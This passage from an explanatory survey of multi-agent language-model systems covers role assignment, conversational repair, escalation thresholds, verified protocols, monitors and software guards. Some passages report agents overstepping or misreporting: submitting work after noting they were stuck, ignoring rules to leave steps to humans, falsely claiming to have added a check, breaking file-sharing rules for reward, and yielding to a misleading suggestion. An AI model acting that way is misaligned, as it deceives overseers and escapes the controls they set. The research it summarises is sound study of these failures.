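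Wu and colleagues found much larger gains from discussion. Their agents first solved the whole puzzle privately, then went through it one character at a time, arguing and revising. On puzzles with four characters, individual agents were right 35% of the time before the debate and 77% after it. Some of the gain may come from the extra steps rather than the exchange, because going through a puzzle step by step is also a good way to solve it alone, and none of the study's six controlled comparisons gave a single agent the same procedure. Showing agents one another's confidence had no significant effect in this study.

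Private answers don't help when each agent lacks a fact it needs. The supplier agents would both have written "Northgate" on a secret ballot. On such tasks, the harness should collect facts before opinions, as the cost form does. The discussion protocol that worked well on HiddenBench also collected facts first.

### What a role consists of

A role prompt such as "You are the senior architect. Design the system and approve all changes" combines an expertise label ("senior architect"), a responsibility ("design the system") and a decision right ("approve all changes"). Developers usually write all three at once, so they can't tell from a better score which one helped.

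MetaGPT, which Hong and colleagues published in 2024, made this kind of bundle popular. Its agents hold jobs in a simulated software company. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, and engineers write the code. Dochkina (2026) writes in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that MetaGPT encodes a company's standard operating procedures as protocols between agents. These procedures fix the order of work and the document each agent must hand over. The fixed order and required documents might help even if every agent had the same title.

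Changing which agents can make decisions has had some measured effects. ChatDev improved after Cemri and colleagues rewrote its role prompts to stop subordinates from ending discussions early, although the sample was small. GPT-5.5 teams on CooperBench did better with a lead agent, but they got a shared task list at the same time. In the loan committee, the parallel version gave the decision to a judge, and the result depended heavily on whether the model was good enough to make it.

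There is less evidence on labels. The same model made different decisions in different loan roles, but the prompts for those roles listed priorities as well as titles. Xu and colleagues' personality prompts also included instructions on how to behave. When the researchers removed those instructions and kept only the trait, the pattern was broadly the same in the one pair of models they tested. A label can evidently change how an agent treats its partners. Calling a model an expert gives it no new facts, and none of these experiments tested whether it makes the model more accurate.

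### Assigned roles and chosen roles

Dochkina tested whether developers need to assign roles. Between February and March 2026, teams of agents worked on synthetic business tasks, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A language model graded each solution on a scale from 0.25 to 1. The table shows a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents.

| Protocol | Who chooses the roles | What an agent sees before it starts work | Quality |
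|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent, for everyone | Its assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent | The finished work of earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent | The roles that others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent | Roles from previous tasks | 0.503 |

The sequential protocol also beat the coordinator in teams of 16, by 14% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 12% with both DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Dochkina concludes that developers should give agents a mission and a protocol, "not a pre-assigned role."

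The pilot suggests that most of the benefit credited to free roles could come from taking turns. Agents chose their own roles in three of the four protocols, and two of those three scored lowest. In the successful one, each agent could see what the others had finished and fill a gap. In the shared protocol, agents chose at the same moment and often picked the same job. Seeing finished work may also explain the advantage over the coordinator, whose agents worked in parallel without reading one another's results. Taking turns is slower, since the last of 16 agents has to wait for 15 others.

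A more direct comparison kept the team at eight agents and tested fixed against free roles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored higher with free roles (0.594) than with fixed ones (0.574), while GLM-5 scored lower with free roles (0.519) than with fixed ones (0.574). Dochkina attributes this difference to a threshold of ability, below which agents need more structure. Claude agents declined to take part 8.6% of the time when they had little to add, compared with 0.8% for GLM-5 agents. Two models are too few to establish a threshold, and Claude's gain is small enough that a different grader might reverse it. The grades came from language models, which may favor longer answers, and no person checked them.

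The experiment casts doubt on the need for stable job titles. Across its tasks, teams of eight agents invented 5,006 different role names. If each agent can see what remains to be done, a developer may not need to assign roles such as analyst and architect in advance.

### Training a model for its role

A prompt assigns a model its role, and training can make the model better at that role. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues introduced MALT, which trains three models to work in sequence. A generator writes an answer, a verifier criticizes it, and a refiner uses the criticism to write a final version.

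MALT assigns credit to each role by sampling several answers from the generator, several critiques of each answer from the verifier, and several revisions for each critique from the refiner. A program then checks the final versions. Suppose the refiner writes four revisions after one critique and three are correct, while another critique of the same answer leads to only one correct revision out of four. The first critique scores 0.75 and the second 0.25, so training makes the verifier more likely to write critiques like the first. The generator's answers are scored the same way, using all the final versions that follow from them. Nobody has to define a good critique, but the number of samples grows quickly. With four at each stage, one question needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 final versions.

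Separate weights for each role aren't always necessary. MATPO, a later method, trains a single model to play two roles. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that the benefit depends on the role, since the generator and evaluator gained from training together, while the voting and orchestrator teams mainly needed a better problem solver.

The largest recent example trains an orchestrator. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) describes Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that learned through reinforcement learning to divide work among subagents. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 and 4,000 for its successor, K2.6. These figures measure the systems' size, not how much of their performance comes from training the orchestrator. The obvious comparison would be with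 a prompted orchestrator running the same model. OpenAI and Anthropic also sell coding tools that run several agents in parallel, but neither discloses in its public documents whether it trains models specifically to coordinate.

Zhang divides an orchestrator's job into deciding when to start a subagent, which agent to give the work to, how agents communicate, how to combine their results and when to stop. None of the works in the survey, which runs to May 4, 2026, explicitly trained the decision to stop. This gap matters because not knowing when to stop is one of the more common failures in MAST. For now, a fixed limit on rounds is more practical than training.

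### When a role rule is enough

To find out whether a model needs training for a role, a developer can test it in that role outside the team. For example, the developer could give a verifier 100 answers, half of them wrong, with clear instructions and everything it needs to check them. If it catches nearly all the errors, it has the skill, and any failures in the team are more likely to come from the order of turns, missing information or a lack of authority. The developer should fix those first. If it misses most of the errors even with better instructions, changing its title is unlikely to help, and it may need training.

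A role rule should therefore be enough for the supplier agents. Each can read its own files and list a cost, so the rule only has to make each agent responsible for doing so and prevent either from approving an order until both have reported. By contrast, the 3B loan judge had a defined job and full authority but couldn't weigh four conflicting opinions, while a larger model in the same position could.

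A lender could train the small judge, replace it with a larger model, or have ordinary code count the four evaluators' votes. Counting votes would make the decision rule predictable, but it would help only if the evaluators could tell good applicants from bad ones.

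## Repair moves when agents misunderstand each other

Even with a sensible speaking order and clear roles, the quality agent may assume that Northgate's $90,000 includes freight. People fix such misunderstandings as they talk, which conversation analysts call repair. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites research showing that people start a repair about once every 1.4 minutes.

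### Who notices the trouble and who corrects it

Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks set out the standard account of repair in 1977, and Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) apply it to language models in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*. A repair starts from a trouble source, such as a vague word or a wrong figure. One speaker initiates the repair by signaling a problem, and the same speaker or the other one completes it with a correction or an explanation. Each step can be taken by "self", the speaker whose message contained the trouble, or by "other", which gives four types of repair.

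| Type | Who notices | Who corrects | Example between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-initiated self-repair | The sender | The sender | The purchasing agent writes, "Northgate costs $90,000. Correction: $96,000 with freight." |
| Other-initiated self-repair | The partner | The sender | The quality agent asks whether the $90,000 includes freight, and the purchasing agent adds $6,000. |
| Self-initiated other-repair | The sender | The partner | The purchasing agent says its total may lack an inspection cost, and the quality agent supplies the $7,000. |
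| Other-initiated other-repair | The partner | The partner | The quality agent writes, "Your total leaves out $7,000 of inspection." |

The first chance for repair comes in the message that contains the trouble, and the second in the partner's reply. If that reply reveals a misunderstanding, the sender gets a third chance. For example, the purchasing agent writes "same as last time," the quality agent starts to approve 40 pumps, and the purchasing agent explains that it meant the same supplier. People usually prefer to let the original speaker correct the problem. This also suits agents that hold different files, since only the purchasing agent can look up the freight.

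A chain of agents may offer no later chance to repair a misunderstanding. In Abbaschian's hypothetical scenario, a head of state asks an assistant to write to the defense ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare or act. The assistant picks the more drastic reading, the ministry's own assistant treats the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary with no sign that the original request was unclear. To allow repair in such a chain, a developer has to give each agent a way to send questions back.

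### How models respond when a user challenges them

The April 2026 study by Lachenmaier and colleagues tested a user with a model, not two agents, so it is only indirect evidence about teams. In each four-turn conversation, a scripted user posed a school math problem, the model answered, the user questioned the answer, and the model replied. The study used 2,511 problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not, such as one with −6 crayons in each row.

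In the second turn, the models should have pointed out that the impossible problems had no answer, but they did so only 18% to 45% of the time, depending on the model. Between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the wrong answers mentioned the issue but still gave a number. The figures for wrong answers are approximate because the classifier that produced them was only 75% accurate.

In the third turn, the user asked "Are you sure?", repeated the question while naming the model's answer, or asked "Shouldn't it be 36?" The answer 36 was never correct. The ranges below cover these challenges.

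| Model | Right answers kept, solvable problems | Wrong answers corrected, impossible problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | About 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97–100% | About 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 34–46%, but 13% after "Shouldn't it be 36?" |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 70B) | 57–69% | 45–52% |
| Mistral 7B | 63–92% | About 20–30% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely corrected themselves. The DeepSeek model corrected many errors but also abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct answers. (An appendix puts its overall accuracy on solvable problems after the challenge at 37%, which is too low to be consistent with these figures.) Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to useful repair, but after the misleading suggestion it answered 36 to 1,127 of the impossible problems, about 200 times as often as after the neutral challenges. GPT-4o showed no such tendency.

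The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and there is no known retest on stronger 2026 models. For a developer, the differences between models matter more than any single score. Asking "Are you sure?" gives an agent no new evidence, so the effect of a rule requiring that question would depend heavily on which model answers it.

### Four repair rules

More specific rules require a fact, a commitment or a calculation. The overhead in this table is inferred from the structure of the exchange, not measured.

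| Rule | Failure it targets | Cost in turns |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the agreement before acting | An agent forgets or drops what it agreed to | None if it accompanies the action, two if the partner must confirm |
| Ask when a needed fact is missing | An agent fills the gap with a guess | Two for each question and answer |
| Answer every direct question | A question goes unanswered and work continues | None if the answer fits in the next message, otherwise one |
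| Recompute before accepting | An agent approves a wrong result | None if the calculation is part of the reply, at least two more if it finds an error |

The case for restating agreements comes from a game in which two agents buy from a shared pool of resources. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash over 2,880 rounds. The agents exchanged up to five messages each, then submitted their purchases separately. If they asked for more than the pool held, both got nothing. This happened in 15.7% of rounds. A judge model found that an agent had abandoned an agreement in 41.7% of these failed rounds. Some agents proposed a split, then worked out a different one from scratch when buying.

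Sharing more facts didn't stop agents from abandoning agreements. With one pair of models, Yao and colleagues put both agents' complete goals in the opening prompts. Mistaken beliefs about the partner fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but abandoned agreements fell only from 14.8% to 13.8%. An agent should therefore restate its commitment right before the purchase, so the harness can check that they match. Yao and colleagues recommend aids of this kind but didn't test them. Restating the commitment may not stop an agent that drops an agreement because it sees a higher reward for itself.

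A developer can make agents ask about missing facts by using a form with required fields. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. Without a form, the booking agent assumes the traveler is an executive leaving from head office. With a form, it finds the departure airport and cabin class fields empty, so it stops and has the chatbot ask the contractor.

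In *AgentAsk*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 logs and classified the errors that occurred when one agent handed work to another: 37% involved a wrong intermediate result, 29% missing information, 27% words or variable names that the two agents understood differently, and 7% work that the receiving agent couldn't do well. A required field catches missing information. Wrong results call for recomputation, and in Sun and colleagues' puzzles, removing the recomputation rule hurt performance more than removing any other.

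The rule on direct questions is meant to prevent failures like the one in CooperBench where one coding agent asked another a question and got no answer. The harness can keep the task open until the partner replies. It should accept "I don't know" as a reply, since a partner that has to give an answer may make one up.

### Finding and repairing the faulty update

These rules are meant to catch errors early. If an error gets through, the agents may build on it for several turns before anyone notices. Starting over would discard everything they had understood correctly. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method designed to find the faulty update and repair only that.

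Suppose an assistant is booking a flight and has recorded that the user wants to pay under $400, leave before 6 p.m. and fly nonstop. The user actually said "not before 6 p.m." The assistant proposes the only flight that fits its record, and the user rejects it. Loci then considers every other flight the user might want. In a simplified version, the weight of each flight x is

weight(x) = ρ^(recorded requirements it meets) × (1 − ρ)^(recorded requirements it breaks)

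where ρ is the assumed chance that any one record is right. Suppose two flights break only the time requirement, one breaks only the price requirement, and one breaks both. With ρ = 0.9, the first three each weigh 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081, and the last weighs 0.009. The score of a record is the share of the total weight that belongs to flights breaking it:

- time: (0.081 + 0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 0.68
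- price: (0.081 + 0.009) / 0.252 = 0.36
- nonstop: 0

The scores can add up to more than 1 because several records may be wrong at once. Loci deletes a record with a very high score, asks the user to confirm one with a moderate score, and resumes the conversation when no score is high enough to justify a check.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of Twenty Questions in which one copy of Llama 3.1 8B asked the questions and another played the user. After a first failure, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 for checking the records one by one from the most recent and 41.8 for restarting. The difference was smaller on requests for hotels and similar services, where Loci needed 2.6 interactions and restarting needed 3.2. Deleting every suspect record worked even better on these requests, probably because the assistant could recover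 a lost detail with one question.

Recovery took longer when the Llama model tried to find its own mistakes. Loci reduced the cost by 41% compared with this self-diagnosis, and both methods confirmed each suspected mistake before removing it. The model's misreading may also have distorted its diagnosis, which would be a reason to give that task to separate software.

The experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and simulated users. Loci also needs a complete list of what the user might want, a goal that doesn't change, and a clear sign of failure. The supplier agents would never have triggered Loci, because both approved the Northgate order.

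### When a repair rule backfires

The main objection to repair rules is that an agent can follow them without resolving the misunderstanding. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a figure from a financial table without giving the year. The model replies, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeats the request, and the model gives a wrong total. Other models in the study wrote a question and then answered it themselves.

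Requiring agents to ask more questions doesn't make the questions better. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tested agents that could ask about a user's standing rules before they needed them. When agents had to ask one question per session, only 6% to 10% of questions from the seven models that asked regularly uncovered a useful rule. Four models that asked by choice did better, at 10% to 22%. Agents also used the answers less accurately when they were required to ask.

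The problem persists in a recent model. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests agents on planning tasks in which an operator knows facts hidden from the agents, only some of them relevant. On one set of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned irrelevant facts as often as relevant ones.

A required check can also do harm. The DeepSeek model abandoned correct answers when asked "Are you sure?" The misleading 36 suggests that a partner shouldn't propose an alternative until the agent has recalculated. The harness can request a new calculation from the facts without showing the disputed answer, then compare the two results. If they differ, the agents should look for the step where the calculations diverge before changing either answer. A form can also require each question to name the missing field, which rules out questions like "Could you provide more context?"

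### Training an agent to ask

Li, Wu and Meng compared a rule that demands a question with training. Their method, CIGAsk, uses reinforcement learning with two rewards besides the one for the final answer. The first measures how much the user's reply helps:

value of a question = log P(right answer | with the reply) − log P(right answer | without it)

A frozen copy of the model supplies these probabilities, so the measure doesn't shift during training. The second reward adds 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and deducts 0.3 for not asking about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one.

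The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B on a set of questions about financial tables, where 16% of the questions were ambiguous. F1 measures how closely the words in an answer match those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Rule: always ask first | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Asking optional | 0.481 | 33% | 41% |
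| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, final answer only | 0.683 | 9% | 4% |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87% | 26% |

The rule did worse than not asking at all, and training did far better than both. But most of the improvement had little to do with asking. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.27 without producing any questions, and the two extra rewards account for only 0.11 of CIGAsk's total gain of 0.48. Because clear requests were so common, about three in five of the trained model's questions were unnecessary.

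The ask-first rule is a weak baseline because it asks a question even when nothing is missing. On a different set of questions, 79% of them ambiguous, it got 7.6% correct, compared with 5.8% for answering at once and 51.1% for CIGAsk. The study didn't test a rule that requires a question only when a field is empty.

AgentAsk offers a better comparison. It uses a separate model to read each message passed between agents and decide whether to ask a question, whom to ask and what to say. Lin and colleagues added it to four existing multi-agent systems running GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5, with no extra training for this role, raised average scores by 4.4 to 4.7 points, while a trained Qwen3 4B raised them by 3.3 to 3.5. The main benefit of training was therefore lower cost. On school math problems in one system, GPT-5 added 34% to the cost and 29% to the response time, compared with 5% and 8% for the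 trained model. Some of GPT-5's gain may come from questions that hint at the answer, since it is much stronger than the agents it was helping.

But a strong model doesn't necessarily ask well when it has to decide for itself whether to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on database tasks with missing or contradictory details, and gave them a tool for asking a simulated person questions. The models solved 86% to 91% of the tasks when given every detail at the start, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask. The researchers also trained a 32-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions. They report that it asked better questions and solved more tasks, and that the gains carried over between database work and software engineering. *SpeakRL*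 (2025), which describes another training method, reports higher task success with shorter conversations.

In CIGAsk and HiL-Bench, the simulated person always had the answer and was willing to give it, but an agent's partner may not know it or may ignore the question. A model that learned to ask questions with cooperative partners would still need a rule for what to do when it gets no useful answer.

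## Escalation and rules enforced by software

When a partner can't supply an answer, an agent can guess, give up or escalate the decision. A developer can instruct agents to escalate, but an agent that doesn't notice a missing fact has no reason to do so. Supporters of training see this as a weakness of rules in general, since a rule has no effect if an agent ignores it. Supporters of redesign reply that software can enforce the rule, but software can do this only for conditions it can detect.

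### A complete escalation procedure

"Escalate if unsure" leaves most of the procedure undecided. For the pump order, the manufacturer would have to settle five things.

| Part | The manufacturer's choice |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A cost field is empty, an agent's totals for the two suppliers are within 5% of each other, or an agent reports a concern that the form doesn't cover |
| Recipient | The purchasing manager, with a named deputy |
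| Information passed on | Both quotes, every listed cost and its source, the concern in the agent's own words, and the decision needed |
| What waits | The ordering tool stays locked, while the agents collect delivery dates and prepare both orders |
| No answer | The request goes to the deputy after four hours, and the order stays locked until one of them replies |

The harness can check the first two triggers itself. The 5% trigger would have caught the original mistake, because the purchasing agent was comparing $96,000 with $100,000 and the quality agent $97,000 with $100,000. The third trigger works only if an agent invokes it, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that checks an agent has to start are unreliable because the agent may skip them.

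When nobody answers an escalation, the system should by default risk the mistake that is easier to undo. A late order is usually easier to fix than a payment to a failing supplier, but if the factory is about to run out of pumps, the manufacturer might preauthorize a small order from Harbor. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a good warning has to arrive while recovery is still possible, so a trigger that fires after payment is of little use.

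An agent can also escalate to a stronger model. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model passes a step to a larger one when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The developer decides how many calls to the larger model each task should use on average, then uses practice tasks to find the threshold that produces about that many.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the agents' decision is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of a review. If the agents act, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. If they escalate and the reviewer is always right, the cost is c. They should therefore escalate when

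(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L

Choosing Northgate by mistake costs the manufacturer $3,000. If a review takes $60 of the manager's time, c/L is 2%, so the agents should escalate whenever their chance of error is above 2%. If the loss were $300, the threshold would be 20%.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) includes reviewers' mistakes in the cost of review. If the manager is wrong with probability e, a review avoids an average loss of (1 − p − e) × L, and the agents should escalate when that exceeds c. With e at 3%, the threshold for the pump order rises from 2% to 5%. If waiting for the manager adds $240 in delay costs, c becomes $300 and the threshold rises to 13%.

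Agents should escalate the cases where the manager's review is expected to save the most. These may not be the cases they find most uncertain, because the manager may be just as unsure. Nobody at the manufacturer knows next year's steel price, for example, so asking the manager to predict it takes time without avoiding much loss. If the manager has time for only 10 reviews a day, the agents should send the 10 with the largest expected savings, in descending order. Each further review is then expected to save no more than the one before.

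### When the agent's confidence is wrong

The calculation depends on knowing p. If the supplier agents have a 10% chance of error but estimate it at 1%, they skip a $60 review and place the order at an expected loss of $300. If the chance is 1% but they estimate it at 10%, they pay $60 to avoid an expected loss of $30. The original agents would probably have been overconfident, because nothing in either agent's files showed that a cost was missing.

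In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested how eight models from the Qwen, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral families make this choice. The tasks covered hotel cancellations, loan approvals, toxic comments and film preferences. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human. In most runs, the prompt stated how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, which gave the model a figure to use for p.

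The models behaved as if they had very different thresholds for escalating. GPT-5-mini was as likely to act as to escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano reached that point at 91%. Llama 3.3 70B tended to escalate even when the stated accuracy was close to 100%. A larger model could be more or less cautious than a smaller one in the same family. When no accuracy was stated, the models behaved as if they expected to be right 76% to 97% of the time, depending on the model, but their actual averages were 75% to 80%.

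DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that the penalty for a wrong action was four times the penalty for escalating, so a model should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows how often each model's choice matched this threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost of an error | 63.9% | 75.8% |
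| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the chance of an error by the cost of an error, and compared the result with the cost of escalating. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on the film task, which was not part of its training. But a few lines of ordinary code could do the same calculation. When the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It still chose correctly about 84% of the time overall, because many of the cost ratios were so extreme that a rough guess was enough, but at the 4-to-1 ratio it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

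The training had therefore taught the model to follow a procedure, not to judge its own reliability. For routine purchases, a developer could avoid that problem by measuring the agents' error rate on past orders and having the harness apply the threshold. New kinds of purchases have no past orders to measure, so the agent itself has to recognize that something is wrong.

### Agents that have to notice the gap

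HiL-Bench tested that ability in software engineering as well as database work. On the engineering tasks, its four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 85% with every detail and only 1% to 9% when they had to ask. To penalize agents for asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues score their questions with

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of questions that address a real gap and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

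When they failed, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 usually hadn't detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 detected gaps more often but didn't always act on them. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment problems, it wrote that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A harness that requires an agent to list its open questions, and refuses the submission until someone answers them, might catch some of these cases but couldn't catch gaps the agent never detected.

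The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions by adding 0.3 to its reward for each question that addressed a gap, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and giving a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Its reported gains come from tests on only 30 new tasks in each field.

Newer models appear to do much better. Scale Labs, which runs the benchmark, lists scores of 79.67 for Muse Wonder 1.0 and 65.32 for GPT-6 Astra. Both are higher than April's best Ask-F1 (57.5%) and best pass rate with questions (39.3%). Some of the improvement may come from better harnesses. The April tests used SWE-Agent, and Trinh, Luu and colleagues note in a follow-up that more complete harnesses, such as Claude Code and Codex, have since become available.

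Agents may also fail to hand over a decision when a written rule tells them to. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on open-source projects with rules about AI contributions. Some rules required the agent to leave a step to a human. Without extra reminders, no agent ever did. Each agent had only 9 or 10 valid runs, however, and an agent that complied a quarter of the time would still fail all 10 runs in about 6% of such tests. The agents complied more often with rules that added a step, such as checking their work, than with rules that told them to stop.

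### Several agents and one manager

A threshold treats each decision separately, but a manager may oversee many agents at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a manager whose agents each handle a different purchase. Each agent is missing one requirement for its purchase, such as the longest acceptable delivery time, which may or may not be in past orders. In each period, an agent can search those orders, do other work on the purchase or wait. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

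Asking doesn't have to stop the agent's own search. An agent with no other work left should keep searching while the manager is unavailable if

q × (h + w/a) > s

where q is the chance that the next search succeeds, h the cost of the manager's answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and s the cost of a search. Suppose h and w are both 1 and the manager is available half the time, so the average wait is two periods. A successful search saves 3. At a cost of 0.1, another search is worthwhile if it has more than about a 3% chance of success. If it succeeds, the agent withdraws the question.

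An agent with other work to do should often ask its manager sooner, because the manager can answer while the agent does that work. A developer therefore shouldn't judge agents only by how rarely they interrupt the manager.

The order in which the manager answers also matters, and no fixed priority score is always best. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, purchase A is urgent, but its missing requirement is probably in the records. Purchase B is less urgent, and its requirement probably isn't in the records. If only these two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If a third purchase that only the manager can resolve is also waiting, the manager should answer B first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for the third. In simulations, a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other had an average cost 18% to 31% lower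 than three common rules for when to ask. The model treats the manager as always right and each search's chance of success as known, so real savings may be smaller.

### Checking a protocol before agents use it

Waiting can also cause a deadlock, in which agents block one another and none can continue. For example, the purchasing agent might lock the budget record and wait for the supplier record, while the quality agent has locked the supplier record and is waiting for the budget record. This deadlock happens only if both agents take their first lock before either takes its second, so 50 test purchases might not reveal it.

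Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, presented a method for finding such faults in advance. It uses TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system moves from one state to another. A state here records each agent's current step, the holder of each lock and the messages waiting for delivery. The method has five steps:

1. A model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the task and lists the agents, the resources they share and the messages each may send to the others.
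2. The model writes a procedure for each agent, which software translates into TLA+. Where an agent will have to use judgment, such as approving or rejecting a report, the procedure includes both outcomes.
3. A program called a model checker explores every state that the agents could reach, within set limits. It looks for deadlocks, two agents holding the same lock, and locks or messages left over at the end.
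4. If the checker finds a fault, it produces a counterexample, the exact sequence of events that leads there. The model uses this to revise the procedures, and the checker runs again.
5. Once the checker finds no faults, each agent receives its procedure as instructions. While the agents work, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that isn't on the list from the first step.

In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper. In the first draft of their procedures, the data analyst stopped after serving each researcher once. The checker found a 97-step sequence in which the reviewer told a researcher to revise a section and the researcher asked for new figures. The analyst had already stopped, so the researcher was left waiting for the figures, the reviewer was waiting for the researcher, and the editor was waiting for the reviewer. The model changed the analyst's procedure so that the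 analyst stayed until every researcher was done. After a second repair, the checker explored 7.7 million states and found no faults.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 48 tasks. The first draft passed on 30 of them (62.5%), including 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. All 48 eventually passed, and none needed more than four repairs. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 failed checks. All nine tasks that used only locks and no messages passed the first time, so the model could already order locks safely. It did worse with messages, retries and revisions.

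### What the proof leaves open

The researchers then ran the tasks with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano agents in four arrangements. The first used the verified procedures and the monitor. The second gave the agents the same tools and instructions derived from the protocol, but its software didn't check their messages and locks against the list. In the third, a mediator program handled every lock and message, so the agents couldn't break those rules. In the fourth, the agents had only a shared chat room. The table shows the GPT-5-mini results, averaged over 432 runs per arrangement.

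| Arrangement | All objectives met | Deadlock or endless loop | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures with a monitor | 81.5% | 8.8% | 93 seconds |
| Procedures as instructions only | 69.7% | 21.1% | 136 seconds |
| Mediator program | 44.7% | 4.5% | 125 seconds |
| Chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% | 229 seconds |

The first two rows compare enforced and requested rules fairly directly. Adding the monitor raised full completion by 12 points and cut deadlocks and loops by more than half. The monitor mattered more with the weaker GPT-5-nano, which lowered the average share of objectives met by about 15 points in the two arrangements with strict software checks and by 30 to 36 points in the other two. No known rerun uses a stronger model, which might follow written procedures well enough to reduce the monitor's advantage.

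Verification itself also helped. On 15 tasks where the monitor stayed the same, replacing a protocol that had failed verification with a repaired one cut deadlocks and loops from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%.

But agents still got stuck in 8.8% of monitored runs, even though the checker had found no deadlock in the protocols. The check assumes that agents carry out the steps in order, and the monitor doesn't enforce that order. The check also covers only a limited model of each task, with no more than three messages waiting in a channel by default. For some hard tasks, the search took too long until the designer model lowered a limit or simplified the retries, so the checked protocol may have left out behavior that the real task needed. The checker also doesn't require the agents to ever finish, because a reviewer may legitimately reject a draft many times. A verified team could therefore still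 have some of the termination failures counted in MAST.

The proof shows even less about the agents' judgment. The checker confirms that the protocol can handle either an approval or a rejection, but it can't determine which one the paper deserves. A verified protocol for the pump order could guarantee that both agents submit a cost form before payment, but it would release the order whether it went to Northgate or Harbor. It also wouldn't detect a false report, such as the coding agent's claim that it had added a check it had promised.

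### A written constitution and a software guard

POLIS, a research program on rules for AI agents, compared rules that agents were asked to follow with rules that were enforced, in situations where agents could gain by breaking them. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports five of the program's studies, with 5,280 episodes in total. In the main study, a planning agent had a restricted file and a task for a specialist. It could use a specialist inside its own organization or one outside, but sending the file outside usually required approval. The outside route was worth 10 points, or 9 with approval. The inside route was worth 10 points at first, then 8, 5 and 2 in later versions, so following the rule by keeping the file inside meant giving up more points in each version.

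The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The table compares four of the six sets of rules, with 384 episodes each.

| Rules | Violations carried out | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Brief written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Written constitution | 0% | 95.1% |
| Software guard | 0% | 95.6% |

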